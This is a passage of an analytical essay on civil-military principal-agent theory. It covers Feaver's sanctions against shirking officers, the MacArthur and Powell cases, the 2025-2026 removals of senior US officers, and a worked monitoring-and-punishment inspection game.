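Strictly, ten levels including the leader have only nine steps between them, which would give 39 percent. The result is also sensitive to the assumed obedience rate, since 95 percent at each of ten steps leaves about 60 percent. Tullock's number is only an illustration, and it assumes that nobody notices a lost order and repeats it. Wood nevertheless infers from it that the Chiefs' own wishes must go unfulfilled quite often, given that the Army's chief alone oversees more than 450,000 active-duty soldiers. The inference is too strong for real armies, which do check and repeat orders. But when a policy fails, civilians may still be unable to tell whether the Chiefs or their subordinates shirked.

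Wood thinks that adding more inspectors has a mixed record at best and proposes that civilians compare the services with each other instead. A car owner who knows nothing about engines can still learn from two mechanics' quotes. Such comparisons are difficult in the United States because the law and agreements between the services give each service its own missions. Wood would remove as many of these restrictions as possible, so that the Army could conduct strategic bombing, for example, and the Navy could carry out ground invasions. Civilians could then compare the results and move money to whichever service did better.

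In the Second World War, President Roosevelt discovered how little staff work supported the American chiefs' plans only when he could compare them with competing plans from the British chiefs. The Air Force was reluctant to plan for slowing a Soviet advance until 1951, when it saw that the Army and the Navy might develop tactical nuclear weapons and take over the mission.

Competition between the services also shaped close air support, the use of aircraft to help troops in contact with the enemy. In the Pace-Finletter Agreement, the Army in effect gave up using fixed-wing aircraft for this mission, and the Air Force promised to provide it. The Air Force then neglected the mission in favour of strategic bombing, so the Army developed helicopters for the job. This led the Air Force to build the A-10, which became one of the most successful aircraft of its kind. Wood reports that the Air Force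 wanted to spend the money elsewhere but kept the A-10 flying because it feared losing the mission.

Rival services can also collude. The Pace-Finletter Agreement was a deal to divide up work, and the services tend to spread budget cuts and increases as evenly as they can. A competing offer also doesn't have to be a good one. When the Joint Chiefs recommended sending another 90,000 servicemen to Vietnam, the head of the Marine Corps offered a plan for only 5,000 more Marines. President Johnson, who wanted a small commitment for electoral reasons, took the Marine plan, though its appeal to him was no evidence that it would work.

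Competition between services also means paying for duplicated forces. Suppose one service spends $10 billion a year on a mission, and civilians pay a second service another $6 billion to do it too. If competition saves a fifth of the first service's spending, or $2 billion, the net cost is $4 billion, and the second force must provide at least that much military value. A second fleet of ordinary warships under the Air Force probably would not be worth its net cost, but the Navy's Polaris missile, which Wood credits partly to rivalry with the Air Force, plausibly could be, because missiles on submarines could retaliate even after an attack had destroyed the United States.

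Wood cites 1975 work by the economist William Niskanen that suggests the opposite about cost. Niskanen predicted that merging competing agencies would raise their total budget, and his strongest evidence came from putting the Army and the Navy under one department. But that merger came at the start of the Cold War, when there were other reasons for American defense spending to rise.

Wood concedes that overlapping missions might simply increase the defense budget, and that the present system may be preferable if civilians do not use what they learn to move money between services. The case for comparison is stronger where two forces already exist for other reasons. The Army and the Marine Corps both supply infantry, and they tried different methods in Vietnam. The Army hunted enemy units, while the Marines preferred to protect villages. Comparing them required no new force, but public support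 for the war was already dwindling by the time the United States shifted towards the Marines' approach.

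## When civilians punish the military

Monitoring can show civilians that an officer shirked, but it won't deter other officers unless they expect civilians to act on what they learn. Feaver identified five kinds of sanction that civilians could use against an officer they caught shirking, and *Agency Theory* lists them.

### Feaver's five sanctions

Closer monitoring is itself a punishment, because officers value autonomy. A defense secretary who learns that a command covered up a failed raid could insist on approving all its raids for the next year. The secretary would learn more about the command, but would also have to read every proposal, and some raids would start too late.

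Civilians can also cut a service's budget or take away its privileges. A budget cut fits officers who exaggerate threats to win a larger share of the budget, because it denies them what they hoped to gain. Suppose the Navy overstates an enemy's submarine fleet to get $3 billion for new ships, and Congress responds by cancelling the ships. The cancellation also hurts sailors who had nothing to do with the estimate, and it leaves the country without ships it needs if part of the threat was real.

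Forcing an officer out is the military equivalent of firing an employee. Under the American "up-or-out" system, officers who aren't promoted within a set time must leave and give up the financial rewards of a longer career, so civilians can end a career by blocking a promotion. They can also make a disgraced officer retire at a lower rank and on less money, though they don't always do so. In 2010 President Obama removed General McChrystal after a magazine printed disparaging remarks that the general and his aides had made about administration officials. Obama still let him retire with four stars, after only about a year at that rank.

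Courts-martial can dismiss or imprison officers who break military law. In 1925 a court-martial convicted Colonel Billy Mitchell, a campaigner for air power, and suspended him for five years. He had told the press that the Army and Navy leadership's conduct was almost treasonable, so the court could easily establish what he had said. Prosecutors would rarely have such clear evidence against an officer who padded an estimate or worked slowly.

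Feaver called any punishment outside these procedures "extralegal" action. It ranges from a private rebuke to Stalin's purges of the 1930s, in which the Soviet regime shot thousands of officers on suspicion of disloyalty. A president might also reprimand an adviser in public or stop inviting the adviser to meetings. Cutting off access requires no hearing or Senate vote, and it can hurt a general whose influence depends on seeing the president.

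Feaver considered whether war might also count as a punishment, since soldiers die in it and a badly run military may lose. He decided that wars were too rare to work as one.

### Popular, hard to replace and armed

A president who fires an admired general has to face the general's supporters in Congress and the press, and the general may know more about the war than anyone who could take over. Even a good replacement would need time to learn the plans. The president may therefore put up with some shirking until the fighting ends.

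Civilians who punish the military face a danger that employers don't, because the military is armed. Feaver points out that many coups began when civilians tried to punish the military. American presidents have little reason to fear a coup, so in the United States a general's popularity and expertise protect against punishment more than the threat of a coup does.

Officers judge their own risk of punishment partly by what has happened to others. If a president does not punish one famous general, officers throughout the senior ranks may therefore think their own punishment less likely, even obscure officers whom the president could easily dismiss.

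### MacArthur and Powell

Bessner and Lorber (2012), in *Toward a Theory of Civil–Military Punishment*, asked when American civilians punish military leaders for shirking. They compared President Truman's treatment of General Douglas MacArthur during the Korean War with President Clinton's treatment of General Colin Powell in the dispute over gay service members. They chose these cases because they saw little doubt that both generals had been insubordinate, so they could study the decision to punish without first determining whether an officer was shirking or honestly pessimistic.

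MacArthur commanded the United Nations forces in Korea and wanted to carry the war to China, while Truman wanted to keep it limited. MacArthur argued his case in public, and in April 1951 the Republican leader in the House read a letter in which MacArthur criticised the president's approach. Truman dismissed him within days. MacArthur came home to parades and an invitation to address Congress, but the Joint Chiefs had agreed to the dismissal and defended it in Senate hearings.

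Powell was chairman of the Joint Chiefs when Clinton took office, and he helped defeat the president's plan to let gay people serve openly. Clinton didn't punish him. Powell stayed until his term ended in September 1993 and retired with his reputation intact.

Bessner and Lorber infer two conditions for punishment from these cases. The issue has to be salient enough for the president to want to punish the officer, and the president needs the military's support for doing so. Truman was trying to avoid a wider war and had the Chiefs behind him. Clinton had won the election mainly on the economy, and the other Chiefs shared Powell's view. Popularity alone can't explain the difference, because Truman dismissed a general who was far more popular than he was.

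Because civilians need military support, they can punish an officer most easily when other officers disapprove of the officer's actions. A general who leaks a plan alone risks punishment, but six chiefs who all give the president the same inflated estimate probably do not, even though their united resistance is the greater threat to civilian control.

Two cases are enough to show that punishment isn't automatic, since a single clear failure to punish would show it. They can't show which condition made the difference, because Truman met both and Clinton apparently met neither. To separate the conditions, researchers would need a case in which the president cared intensely about the issue but the military backed the offender, or one in which the president cared little but had the military's support. The cases also differ in other ways. MacArthur was a field commander in wartime and Truman had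 been president for six years, while Powell was the president's chief military adviser and Clinton had just taken office. Bessner and Lorber drew their conditions from these two cases, so testing them requires new ones.

Their choice of cases also leaves out the most common kinds of shirking. When an officer delays or exaggerates, civilians may fail to punish because they aren't sure what happened, and two conspicuous cases are unlikely to reveal this problem. Even Powell's case is less clear than MacArthur's, since part of what he did was answer the Senate's questions.

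### The willingness to be punished

Truman's order dismissing MacArthur worked because MacArthur gave up his command and his staff obeyed his successor. If they had refused, Truman would have needed other soldiers to remove MacArthur. Feaver therefore wrote that "the power to punish rests on a normative foundation", meaning the military's willingness to be punished. This is why he limited the theory to settled democracies.

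An officer who can ignore a dismissal has no punishment to weigh against the gains from shirking. Feaver suggested that his theory might help explain countries where coups are a real danger, since a coup is the most extreme form of shirking and turns the agent into the principal. But he expected it to need significant changes first.

*Agency Theory* replies that regional bodies can supply the missing sanctions. It also proposes measures aimed at the army alone. For instance, the African Union could expel an offending army from its standby battalions, and other countries could withdraw training and assistance. For monitoring, the paper points to the African Peer Review Mechanism, under which African governments assess one another, but acknowledges that it has little influence because participation is voluntary.

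The paper argues that the strength of any such deterrent depends on how much civilians will invest in it. But even well-funded outside sanctions can fall on the wrong people. If a general pads the budget and foreign colleges expel the country's officers in response, a captain who had no part in it loses a year of training. A weak government would also have to ask foreigners to punish its own army, which might provoke the coup it feared. Regional bodies can make up for some of the civilians' unwillingness to invest, but probably not most of it.

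The paper is more convincing in its advice to new democracies. Reformers often try to teach officers a professional ethos, but this takes years to develop. In the meantime, civilians would be wise to assume that the army will want to shirk, and to set up whatever monitoring and sanctions they can.

### The removals of 2025 and 2026

Recent dismissals in the United States have been an unusually hard test of the military's willingness to be punished. In February 2025 President Trump fired General CQ Brown, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, about 16 months into a four-year term. Defense Secretary Hegseth removed Admiral Lisa Franchetti, who led the Navy, and General James Slife, the Air Force's vice chief of staff. More departures followed, and Axios' *All of the top military leaders who have exited under Hegseth* (2026) lists them. In April 2026, a few weeks into a war with Iran, General Randy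 George stepped down as the Army's chief of staff more than a year early, reportedly because Hegseth told him to.

Counts of the purge vary with who is included. CBS News' running list, *Here are the military and civilian leaders who've been fired, forced out*, had at least 20 people on it by early September 2026. It includes civilian officials and people who resigned, so it is not a count of punished officers. In June, Schmitt (2026), in *Combat Experience as a Strategic Resource*, counted more than two dozen senior officers whom Hegseth had forced out, with over 900 years of military experience between them. Schmitt compares the loss with the Red Army purges, though Hegseth's officers were not killed.

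The number is much larger when blocked promotions are included. Robbins, in *Pete Hegseth’s Campaign to Remake the U.S. Military*, an October 2026 article based on an interview with the *New York Times* reporter Greg Jaffe, counts more than 80 generals and admirals fired or denied promotion, or 10 percent of the most senior officers. Almost half were women or members of minorities. Blocked promotions belong in the count because they can end a career under the up-or-out system. They are also a new use of the secretary's power. GIWPS's *Hegseth Removes Black and Female Officers From Promotion List*, an analysis from a Georgetown University institute, reports that senior military officials could not recall an earlier defense secretary striking individual names from a vetted list.

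Hegseth himself gave a still larger figure in a speech on 30 September 2026, saying that the Pentagon had eliminated roughly one in five generals and admirals (CBS News, *Hegseth says generals who "clung to the woke department"*). That figure includes position cuts as well as firings. He had planned since the previous year to abolish senior posts, more than 120 of them according to Baldor's (2025) *Hegseth’s plan to cut senior military jobs could hit more than 120*. Abolishing a post doesn't necessarily punish anyone, since its holder may move to another job or may have been about to retire.

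Officials have said little about why particular officers were removed. The Pentagon gave no reason when George left, and The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) noted that the same was true of many earlier firings. The Daily Beast quoted a senior defense official as saying only that "it was time for a leadership change in the Army". General Timothy Haugh, who ran the National Security Agency, was fired without official explanation shortly after the activist Laura Loomer had reportedly pressed Trump to fire him. Hegseth gave a broader reason in his September speech, saying that generals who had clung to what he called the "woke department" no longer worked there.

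### The case for the removals and the case against

The administration's best argument is that civilians are entitled to choose their commanders. By law, the chairman and the service chiefs serve at the president's pleasure. PBS's *Army secretary's resignation adds to turmoil at Pentagon under Hegseth* reports that Dan Driscoll, the Army's civilian head, visited George at home after the firing and hugged him. Driscoll then testified that, under the American system, civilian leaders "get to pick the leaders that they want". He resigned four months later, reportedly on bad terms with Hegseth, so his testimony is hard to dismiss as loyalty.

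Trump and Hegseth also present the changes as a return to merit. The Washington Examiner's *The military leaders fired within Trump's first three months* says that they gave no detailed explanations for those early firings, but that many of the officers had publicly supported the Biden administration's diversity programs, which both men think harmed the military.

Brooks, De Bruin and McLauchlin (2026), in *How Hegseth’s Ideological Transformation Has Damaged the U.S. Military*, argue that remaking the military to fit Hegseth's ideological views threatens national security. In *The War on Military Talent* (2026), a Council on Foreign Relations report, Linda Robinson finds that a disproportionate share of the officers dismissed without a stated cause were women or Black, and that some men apparently lost their positions for supporting the advancement of qualified women. She expects the military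 to lose experienced leaders and to have more trouble recruiting. These effects may take years to appear in recruitment figures or in combat, and they will be hard to separate from those of the war with Iran.

The critics' case is compatible with Driscoll's, because a president can use a lawful power badly. Civilians have the right to be wrong about generals as well as about wars. But the Senate also has a say, because it confirms senior officers. Jaffe told Robbins that by October the Army still had no chief of staff because Hegseth couldn't get one confirmed. This is an unusual form of the replacement problem, since the Army has plenty of qualified generals but Congress and the secretary can't agree on one.

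The removed officers have behaved as Feaver's theory requires. Jaffe observes that Brown, George and Franchetti have not spoken out, although he is sure they feel betrayed and angry. He thinks they want to protect the institution. So they seem to have remained willing to be punished, even though they probably thought the punishments unjust. The removals are harder to fit with Bessner and Lorber's second condition. Nothing suggests that Hegseth first secured the support of the other senior officers, and so far he seems to have needed only their acquiescence. But Bessner and Lorber were explaining punishment for shirking, and these officers may not have been removed for shirking.

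### Did the officers shirk?

Brown and Franchetti are the clearest cases of officers who lost their jobs for something other than shirking. Hegseth had earlier suggested firing Brown for promoting diversity policies, and had called Franchetti a "DEI hire" (diversity, equity and inclusion). But diversity was the Biden administration's policy, so an officer who promoted it then was working, in the theory's sense. Military.com's *Fired* (2025) calls Franchetti's tenure largely uneventful, without any dramatic policy that would have conflicted with the new administration's aims. Bergen (2025), in an analysis for CNN, saw no sign that failure in battle or insubordination explained that first round of firings.

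Lieutenant General Jeffrey Kruse seems to have lost his job as head of the Defense Intelligence Agency over an unwelcome finding. According to the Star Tribune's *Hegseth is purging military leaders with little explanation*, the agency had cast doubt on Trump's statement that American air strikes had "obliterated" Iran's nuclear program. An intelligence chief who reports such doubts to civilians is doing his job. Leaking them to embarrass the president would be shirking, but the Pentagon never officially accused Kruse of that or gave any other reason for his removal.

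George may have shirked in Feaver's sense. The New Republic relays a *Washington Post* report that Hegseth fired him for stalling on ending investigations of Army aviators who had broken safety rules to fly low over the musician Kid Rock's mansion. If Hegseth had lawfully ordered George to close the cases, a deliberate delay was shirking, even if George was right about flight safety. If Hegseth had only made his wishes known, George could reasonably think it was still his duty to enforce the rules. A source gave CBS News a different explanation, that Hegseth wanted an Army chief who would carry out his and Trump's agenda.

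That explanation describes selection, which Feaver treated as a form of monitoring, not punishment. A president who replaces a loyal general with one who shares the president's views narrows the preference gap without accusing anyone of misconduct. The Pentagon's praise for General Christopher LaNeve, who became acting Army chief, fits this reading. TRT World reported that its spokesman called LaNeve "completely trusted" by Hegseth to carry out the administration's vision.

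Lawfare offers a darker interpretation, "stacking", in which a regime protects itself by purging officers who might resist or question its policies and promoting others for personal loyalty instead of competence. This makes the army less able to fight a strong foreign enemy. LaNeve's appointment fits both interpretations, because a president could have chosen a trusted general with decades of experience whether he wanted an effective ally or a personal loyalist. Better evidence would be how the administration treats a trusted general who tells it something unwelcome.

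The public record has too little detail to show why most of the officers lost their posts. But in the best-documented cases, selection, earlier obedience and unwelcome findings explain more than shirking does.

### What officers can safely say

If Hegseth had removed only officers who disobeyed or campaigned against civilian decisions, and had said so, candid officers would have little to fear. They could object in private, carry out the decision and keep their jobs. Without stated reasons, they have to guess what the removed officers did wrong. *Firing fears ripple through "Mean Girls" Pentagon* (Axios, April 2026) quotes an administration official describing people at the Pentagon as worried about "the next perceived slight". Officers with that worry may avoid not only shirking but also much legitimate conduct, such as objecting in private.

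Choosing commanders who agree with the president distorts officers' sense of what is allowed less than punishing disagreement does, because it doesn't treat disagreement as an offence. But ambitious generals will still notice which opinions lead to promotion. The president gets commanders who need less monitoring, but loses some of the disagreement that helps civilians judge military advice.

Punishing officers for obeying an earlier administration is worse, because it can encourage shirking. James Lindsay, in the Council on Foreign Relations' *Hegseth's Unmaking of the U.S. Military*, warns that officers now have to worry that faithfully carrying out today's orders could harm their careers later. A colonel ordered to run a program that the other party hates, two years before an election, may be safest doing as little as possible and signing nothing. Fear of punishment deters shirking only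 to the extent that shirking is riskier than working, as the numerical game in the next section makes precise.

Kruse's removal could more directly affect what civilians know, because civilians who punish people for bad news weaken one of their own means of monitoring. An analyst who thinks an air strike failed may write that its results are uncertain, and the president may then decide against a second strike that was needed.

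There is some evidence that military advice has already changed, although officers have not stopped objecting. ProPublica reported that military leaders warned Hegseth in 2025 not to end a program for reducing civilian harm, and that he overruled them. But Jaffe thinks that General Dan Caine, Brown's successor as chairman, speaks less bluntly in private than earlier chairmen did. In Jaffe's account, Caine says "it's not my job to say whether something is a good idea", only whether the military can do it. Jaffe contrasts this with the generals who told President Biden privately that leaving Afghanistan so quickly was a bad idea and then carried out the withdrawal.

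Jaffe was not present for these conversations, and a chairman might take this narrow view of the job for reasons other than fear. If Trump and Hegseth want only an answer about feasibility, Caine is working in Feaver's sense when he gives them one, but they would still have to learn from someone else whether the operation was wise.

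## The monitoring and punishment game, with a worked example

In Feaver's game, officers who are unsure what they can safely do have to guess how civilians will react, and civilians have to guess what officers will do when left alone.

Civilians move first. They choose between non-intrusive monitoring, which leaves the military considerable autonomy, and intrusive monitoring, which places some burden on civilians but detects more shirking. The military sees their choice and then works or shirks. If it shirks, civilians may or may not find out, and if they do, they choose whether to punish it.

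To choose well, civilians have to work backwards through the game. They predict what the military would do under each kind of monitoring, then pick the kind that leaves them better off.

### When the military works

Sulmasy and Yoo restate Feaver's condition for obedience. The military follows civilian policy when that pays more than following its own preferences, once it has subtracted the expected cost of getting caught. That cost is the chance that civilians detect the shirking, times the chance that they then punish it, times the size of the penalty. In terms of the preference gap, the military works if

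preference gap ≤ chance of detection × chance of punishment × penalty

The right-hand side is the deterrent. Its units are arbitrary, so only comparisons between the numbers are meaningful. Sulmasy and Yoo conclude that resistance becomes more likely as the gap widens, as detection or punishment becomes less likely, or as punishment becomes less severe.

Both chances are the officers' own estimates, so a president who fully intends to punish shirking will deter nobody if the generals think the threat is a bluff. The penalty also varies from officer to officer. A rising colonel who is dismissed can lose the rest of a career, but a four-star general who plans to retire in six months loses much less. The officers with the most influence over policy may therefore be the hardest to deter, unless they care a great deal about how they leave.

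The example below replaces Feaver's general parameters with invented numbers. It also simplifies the game to one round, two levels of monitoring, and a military that either shirks or doesn't. Punishing the military does civilians no direct harm, so their reluctance to punish appears only as a lower chance of punishment. Officers can't bargain for more resources, although Coletta and Feaver later expected them to do so when monitoring improved.

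The example also treats the preference gap and the chance of punishment as independent, although they are probably connected. *Agency Theory* quotes Feaver as writing that officers' expectations depend on how far the two sides' preferences overlap and on each side's political strength. A policy that the whole officer corps dislikes, for instance, widens the gap and makes punishment less likely.

### Four outcomes

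Suppose a president orders a small air campaign that the generals would rather avoid, and they can shirk by dragging out the planning. Civilians get 10 if the military works, 4 if it shirks undetected, and 8 if they detect the shirking, perhaps because they can order a new plan in time to use it. Non-intrusive monitoring detects 20 percent of shirking and doesn't reduce the civilians' payoff. Intrusive monitoring detects 80 percent but reduces their payoff by 2. Punishment reduces the military's payoff by 10.

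Let the preference gap be 4, and let officers expect civilians to punish 70 percent of the shirking they detect. Under intrusive monitoring the deterrent is

0.8 × 0.7 × 10 = 5.6

This is more than 4, so the military works. Under non-intrusive monitoring the deterrent is only 0.2 × 0.7 × 10 = 1.4, so the military shirks. Civilians get 10 − 2 = 8 from intrusive monitoring and 4 + 0.2 × 4 = 4.8 from non-intrusive monitoring, so they monitor intrusively.

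Small changes to these numbers produce every other combination of monitoring and conduct. Each pair of figures in the table gives the result under non-intrusive monitoring first, then under intrusive monitoring.

| Preference gap | Chance of punishment | Monitoring cost | Deterrent | Civilians' payoff | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.7 | 2 | 1.4 / 5.6 | 4.8 / 8 | Intrusive monitoring, working |
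| 4 | 0.3 | 2 | 0.6 / 2.4 | 4.8 / 5.2 | Intrusive monitoring, shirking |
| 1 | 0.7 | 2 | 1.4 / 5.6 | 10 / 8 | Autonomy, working |
| 4 | 0.3 | 3 | 0.6 / 2.4 | 4.8 / 4.2 | Autonomy, shirking |

When officers put the chance of punishment at only 30 percent, intrusive monitoring no longer deters them, but civilians still choose it because it catches more shirking. Feaver thought the Clinton years looked like this. This outcome would be much rarer if civilians always punished the shirking they detected, as the standard models assume. The deterrent under intrusive monitoring would then be 8, so the military would shirk only if the gap were above 8, twice its value here. With the gap at 4, intrusive monitoring begins to deter once officers put the chance of punishment at 50 percent.

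With a gap of 1, the military works even under non-intrusive monitoring, and monitoring it intrusively would waste 2. Its obedience still depends on the threat of punishment, although from outside it looks like Huntington's ideal of an autonomous and obedient army. If officers came to think that civilians would punish less than half of the shirking they detect, the deterrent under non-intrusive monitoring would fall below 1, and civilians would have to monitor intrusively to keep the military working.

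Raising the monitoring cost to 3 makes civilians give up intrusive monitoring of a military they can't deter from shirking. An observer could easily mistake this for trust, because civilians also leave the military alone when they trust it to do what they want. Here the military is shirking, and non-intrusive monitoring would reveal only a fifth of the shirking.

If officers expected civilians to punish 70 percent of detected shirking, the same cost would not discourage intrusive monitoring. Civilians would get 10 − 3 = 7 from it, still well above 4.8. A president who believed that officers expected punishment 70 percent of the time, when they actually expected it 30 percent of the time, would choose intrusive monitoring and get 4.2, slightly less than by doing nothing.

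### Watching a military that shirks anyway

Intrusive monitoring can help civilians by making the military work, which is where most of the gain comes from when the threat of punishment is credible. If the military will shirk under either kind of monitoring, civilians gain only from catching it more often:

(0.8 − 0.2) × 4 = 2.4

Civilians will accept a monitoring cost of 2 for that, but not 3. If detection recovered nothing, they would get 4 − 2 = 2 with intrusive monitoring and 4 without it, so they would not use it. At a monitoring cost of 2, each detection must recover at least 2 ÷ 0.6, or about 3.3, to make intrusive monitoring worthwhile.

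How much civilians recover depends on the kind of shirking and when they find it. If they discover a padded troop estimate before a decision, they can ask for another one and lose little, but identifying a leaker after the story has appeared doesn't let them take the story back. A president who doesn't expect to punish anyone should therefore spend more effort checking estimates and plans than hunting for leakers. The advice might change in a longer game, since catching a leaker now could make it easier to punish the next one.

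### Punishing officers who worked

So far, only officers who shirk have risked removal. If civilians sometimes also remove officers who work, by mistake or for an unrelated reason, then officers expect some loss even when they work, and only the extra loss they expect from shirking deters them from it.

Suppose officers who work face a 30 percent chance of removal. Their expected loss is 0.3 × 10 = 3. When officers expect civilians to punish 70 percent of detected shirking, the deterrent under intrusive monitoring falls to

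5.6 − 3 = 2.6

The gap is 4, so the military now shirks, and the civilians' payoff drops from 8 to 5.2, not counting the loss of good officers. With these numbers, the military works only if the chance of mistaken removal is at most 16 percent.

Economists have studied the same problem in criminal courts. *Judicial Errors and Crime Deterrence* credits a 1986 model by Png with showing that convicting innocent people makes obeying the law less attractive, just as acquitting guilty people makes breaking it more attractive. In the standard theory, the two errors weaken deterrence equally. In the example, removing 30 percent of working officers weakens deterrence as much as cutting a shirker's overall chance of punishment from 56 percent to 26 percent. Rizzolli and Stanca (2012) show that the two errors no longer have equal effects when people are averse to risk, as officers with careers and pensions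 to lose may well be.

Harsher penalties can compensate only if shirking is still more likely to be punished than working. With a 56 percent chance of punishment for shirking and a 30 percent chance for working, the penalty would have to rise from 10 to about 15.4 to restore a deterrent of 4. If working officers faced a 60 percent chance, a harsher penalty would make shirking more attractive relative to working, because officers who worked would be more likely to be punished than those who shirked.

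Mistaken punishment weakens deterrence less if it falls on everyone alike. *Wrongful Convictions Do Lower Deterrence*, by Garoupa and Rizzolli, concludes that wrongful convictions lower deterrence in general, in response to the argument that deterrence can survive them when they affect the innocent and the guilty equally. The military example shows one reason equal treatment may not preserve deterrence. Suppose a defense secretary abolishes three posts in ten at random. An officer can lose a post only once, so the threat of punishment matters only in the other 70 percent of cases. The deterrent falls to 0.7 × 5.6 = 3.92, just under the gap.

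*Does Wrongful Conviction Lower Deterrence?* gives a different reason to worry less about wrongful punishment weakening deterrence. Someone who decides not to commit a murder need not fear being wrongly convicted of it, because there will be no body and no investigation. Some military shirking is like this. An officer who decides not to leak a document usually has no leak to answer for, although someone else may leak it. But an officer who gives an honest high estimate produces the same evidence as one who pads an estimate, so the argument is weakest for the kinds of shirking that civilians find hardest to recognize.

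Removing officers for having carried out an earlier administration's policy does more harm than removing them at random, because the risk of removal then falls almost entirely on officers who work rather than those who shirk. The 30 percent figure is an illustration, not an estimate for the removals of 2025 and 2026.

### If civilians cannot commit to monitor

Feaver's game requires civilians to stick with the monitoring they have chosen, but they have a reason to stop. Once intrusive monitoring has persuaded the military to work, civilians find no shirking and could avoid the burden of monitoring by quietly stopping. Officers who expect them to stop have no reason to work in the first place.

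The political scientist George Tsebelis studied this problem in a game between criminals and police. In this inspection game, the two sides choose at the same time, so the police can't influence criminals by committing to a level of enforcement in advance. *Is the Severity of the Penalty an Effective Deterrent?* (Chiarini and Marzano, 2016) explains that Tsebelis accused earlier writers of a "Robinson Crusoe fallacy", treating a thinking opponent as if it were part of nature. A farmer can take the chance of rain as given, but a criminal's decisions affect how often the police patrol.

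In the inspection game applied to the military, with a gap of 4, a monitoring cost of 2 and a 70 percent chance of punishment, no pair of definite choices is stable. If civilians monitor intrusively, the military works. If the military works, civilians would rather stop monitoring. Once they stop, the military would rather shirk, so civilians want to monitor again. In the only equilibrium, each side chooses at random, with probabilities that leave the other indifferent between its two options.

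For officers to be indifferent, the deterrent must equal the gap, so the average chance of detection has to be 4 ÷ (0.7 × 10), or about 57 percent. Detection is 20 percent without intrusive monitoring and 80 percent with it, so civilians must monitor intrusively

(0.57 − 0.20) ÷ 0.60 ≈ 62 percent of the time.

For civilians to be indifferent, the expected gain from catching more shirking must equal the monitoring cost. That gain is 2.4 if the military shirks and nothing if it works, so the military must shirk

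2 ÷ 2.4 ≈ 83 percent of the time.

If civilians start punishing everything they detect, an average detection rate of 40 percent is enough to leave officers indifferent between working and shirking, so intrusive monitoring falls to about 33 percent of the time. Shirking stays at about 83 percent, because the chance of punishment isn't part of the calculation of the shirking rate. *Finite Population Dynamics Resolve the Central Paradox of the Inspection Game* (2025) gives the simplest form of this result, in which the crime rate equals the cost of an inspection divided by the inspector's reward for catching a criminal, and the penalty affects only how often the inspector looks.

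In Chiarini and Marzano's explanation, a tougher penalty frightens offenders at first, but the police notice that crime has fallen and ease off, and then crime returns. Tsebelis (1990) used the conclusion as his title, *Penalty has no Impact on Crime*. It contradicts the economist Gary Becker's influential 1968 argument for combining very high penalties with a low chance of catching offenders, which would save money on policing.

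### What commitment changes

The inspection game and Feaver's game have the same payoffs but differ in whether civilians can commit to monitoring before the military acts. Civilians get an average of about 5.7 without commitment, whether they punish 70 percent of detected shirking or all of it, and 8 if they can commit to constant intrusive monitoring.

Civilians could do better still by committing to random checks. *Recursive Inspection Games* (von Stengel 2014) compares an inspector who chooses at the same time as the inspected party with one who can commit in advance, using something like a roulette wheel whose odds the other side can verify. The inspection rate is the same in both cases, but the inspected party complies if the rate is a binding commitment. In the military example, civilians would announce that they will monitor intrusively 62 percent of the time, or very slightly more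 so that officers do better by working. Officers would know the odds but not the days, and would work. Civilians would get 10 − 0.62 × 2, or about 8.8.

Commitment also makes tougher punishment useful. If civilians punished all the shirking they detected, they could reduce the announced rate to 33 percent and get about 9.3, with the military still working. This is the saving Becker had in mind.

*Penalty and crime with lumpy choices* (Franckx, 2002) shows that even an inspector who can't commit will always inspect if catching the violation is worth the cost and the penalty is too weak to deter it. This is the combination of intrusive monitoring and shirking in the table. The paper also shows that such an inspector never inspects if catching violations isn't worth the cost. So when intrusive monitoring costs 3, civilians who can't commit never use it, even if officers expect them to punish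 70 percent of what they detect. They get 4.8, whereas committing to constant monitoring would give them 7.

### Objections to Tsebelis's result

Economists have also challenged the assumption that choices are all-or-nothing. Franckx describes an objection from Jack Hirshleifer and Eric Rasmusen, who thought this assumption hid the effect of penalties. In their analogy, a shopper who can buy either 50 apples or none may still buy none after the price falls, but might buy two or three if apples were sold singly. In their model, criminals who can choose their level of crime do respond to penalties, even if the police can't commit to a strategy in advance. Officers often have this kind of choice, since they can pad an estimate by 5 percent or by 50. Tsebelis replied with another model in which even large changes in penalties left crime unchanged.

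Chiarini and Marzano object that the two sides' payoffs are rarely independent. In their example, a tax agency keeps the fines it collects, so a higher fine makes inspections more worthwhile and evasion falls. Civilians don't collect anything from a general they dismiss, so Tsebelis's assumption of independent payoffs is more reasonable for armies than for taxes. But they might gain a more willing replacement. If that made each punishment worth a further 2 to them, raising the chance of punishment from 70 to 100 percent would reduce shirking slightly, from about 62 percent to 56 percent of the time.

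They also doubt that people choose at random. Defense secretaries don't decide that way whether to call for an audit, and generals don't decide that way how to write a plan. Drawing on work by John Harsanyi, Chiarini and Marzano offer a more natural interpretation, in which each player makes a definite choice, influenced by small reasons that the other can't see. On that interpretation, the 83 percent means that if many officers faced the same choice with slightly different stakes, about five in six would shirk.

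### How far real civilians can commit

Feaver's order of moves fits the formal parts of American oversight well. Congress writes reporting requirements into law, and the 1958 law that took the Joint Chiefs out of operational control still binds presidents. Officers know these rules before they act, and no defense secretary can suspend them briefly and unannounced to save effort.

The inspection game fits the secretary's attention better. A law can require a report but can't make anyone read it, and officers seldom know whether anyone has. The long wargame reports that senior officials leave unread are an example. An officer who hides a problem on page 200 is counting on the reader being too busy to find it, and harsher punishment may do little to deter the officer if it also leads the reader to check less.

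Most oversight combines the two, so commitment is a matter of degree. Both games last one round, but civilians deal with the same generals for years. This gives them another reason to keep checking, because a secretary who ignores this year's reports will find it harder to convince anyone that next year's reports matter.

Experiments also suggest that Tsebelis was partly right. *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction* (2026), a paper on incentives for overseeing AI systems, reviews laboratory studies and reports that higher punishment reduces inspection, but that offenders respond to penalties more than the inspection game predicts. The participants were not generals, and none of them had to consider an officer's allies in Congress, so the results are better evidence of the direction of the effect than of its size in the Pentagon.

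The same review describes how a principal who can't commit can regain some of that ability by delegating the monitoring to a supervisor with separate rewards. For example, an inspector general whose career depends on finding problems will keep looking for them even after the defense secretary has lost interest. The danger is collusion, because an inspector who works beside the same officers for years may find it more comfortable, or more rewarding, to report that all is well.

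## Tests on the US military in the Cold War and the 1990s

Feaver tested his theory on the American record since 1945, starting from a prediction Huntington made in 1957. Huntington thought the United States could not hold out against the Soviet Union unless Americans became more conservative and gave their officers more autonomy.

### Huntington's failed prediction

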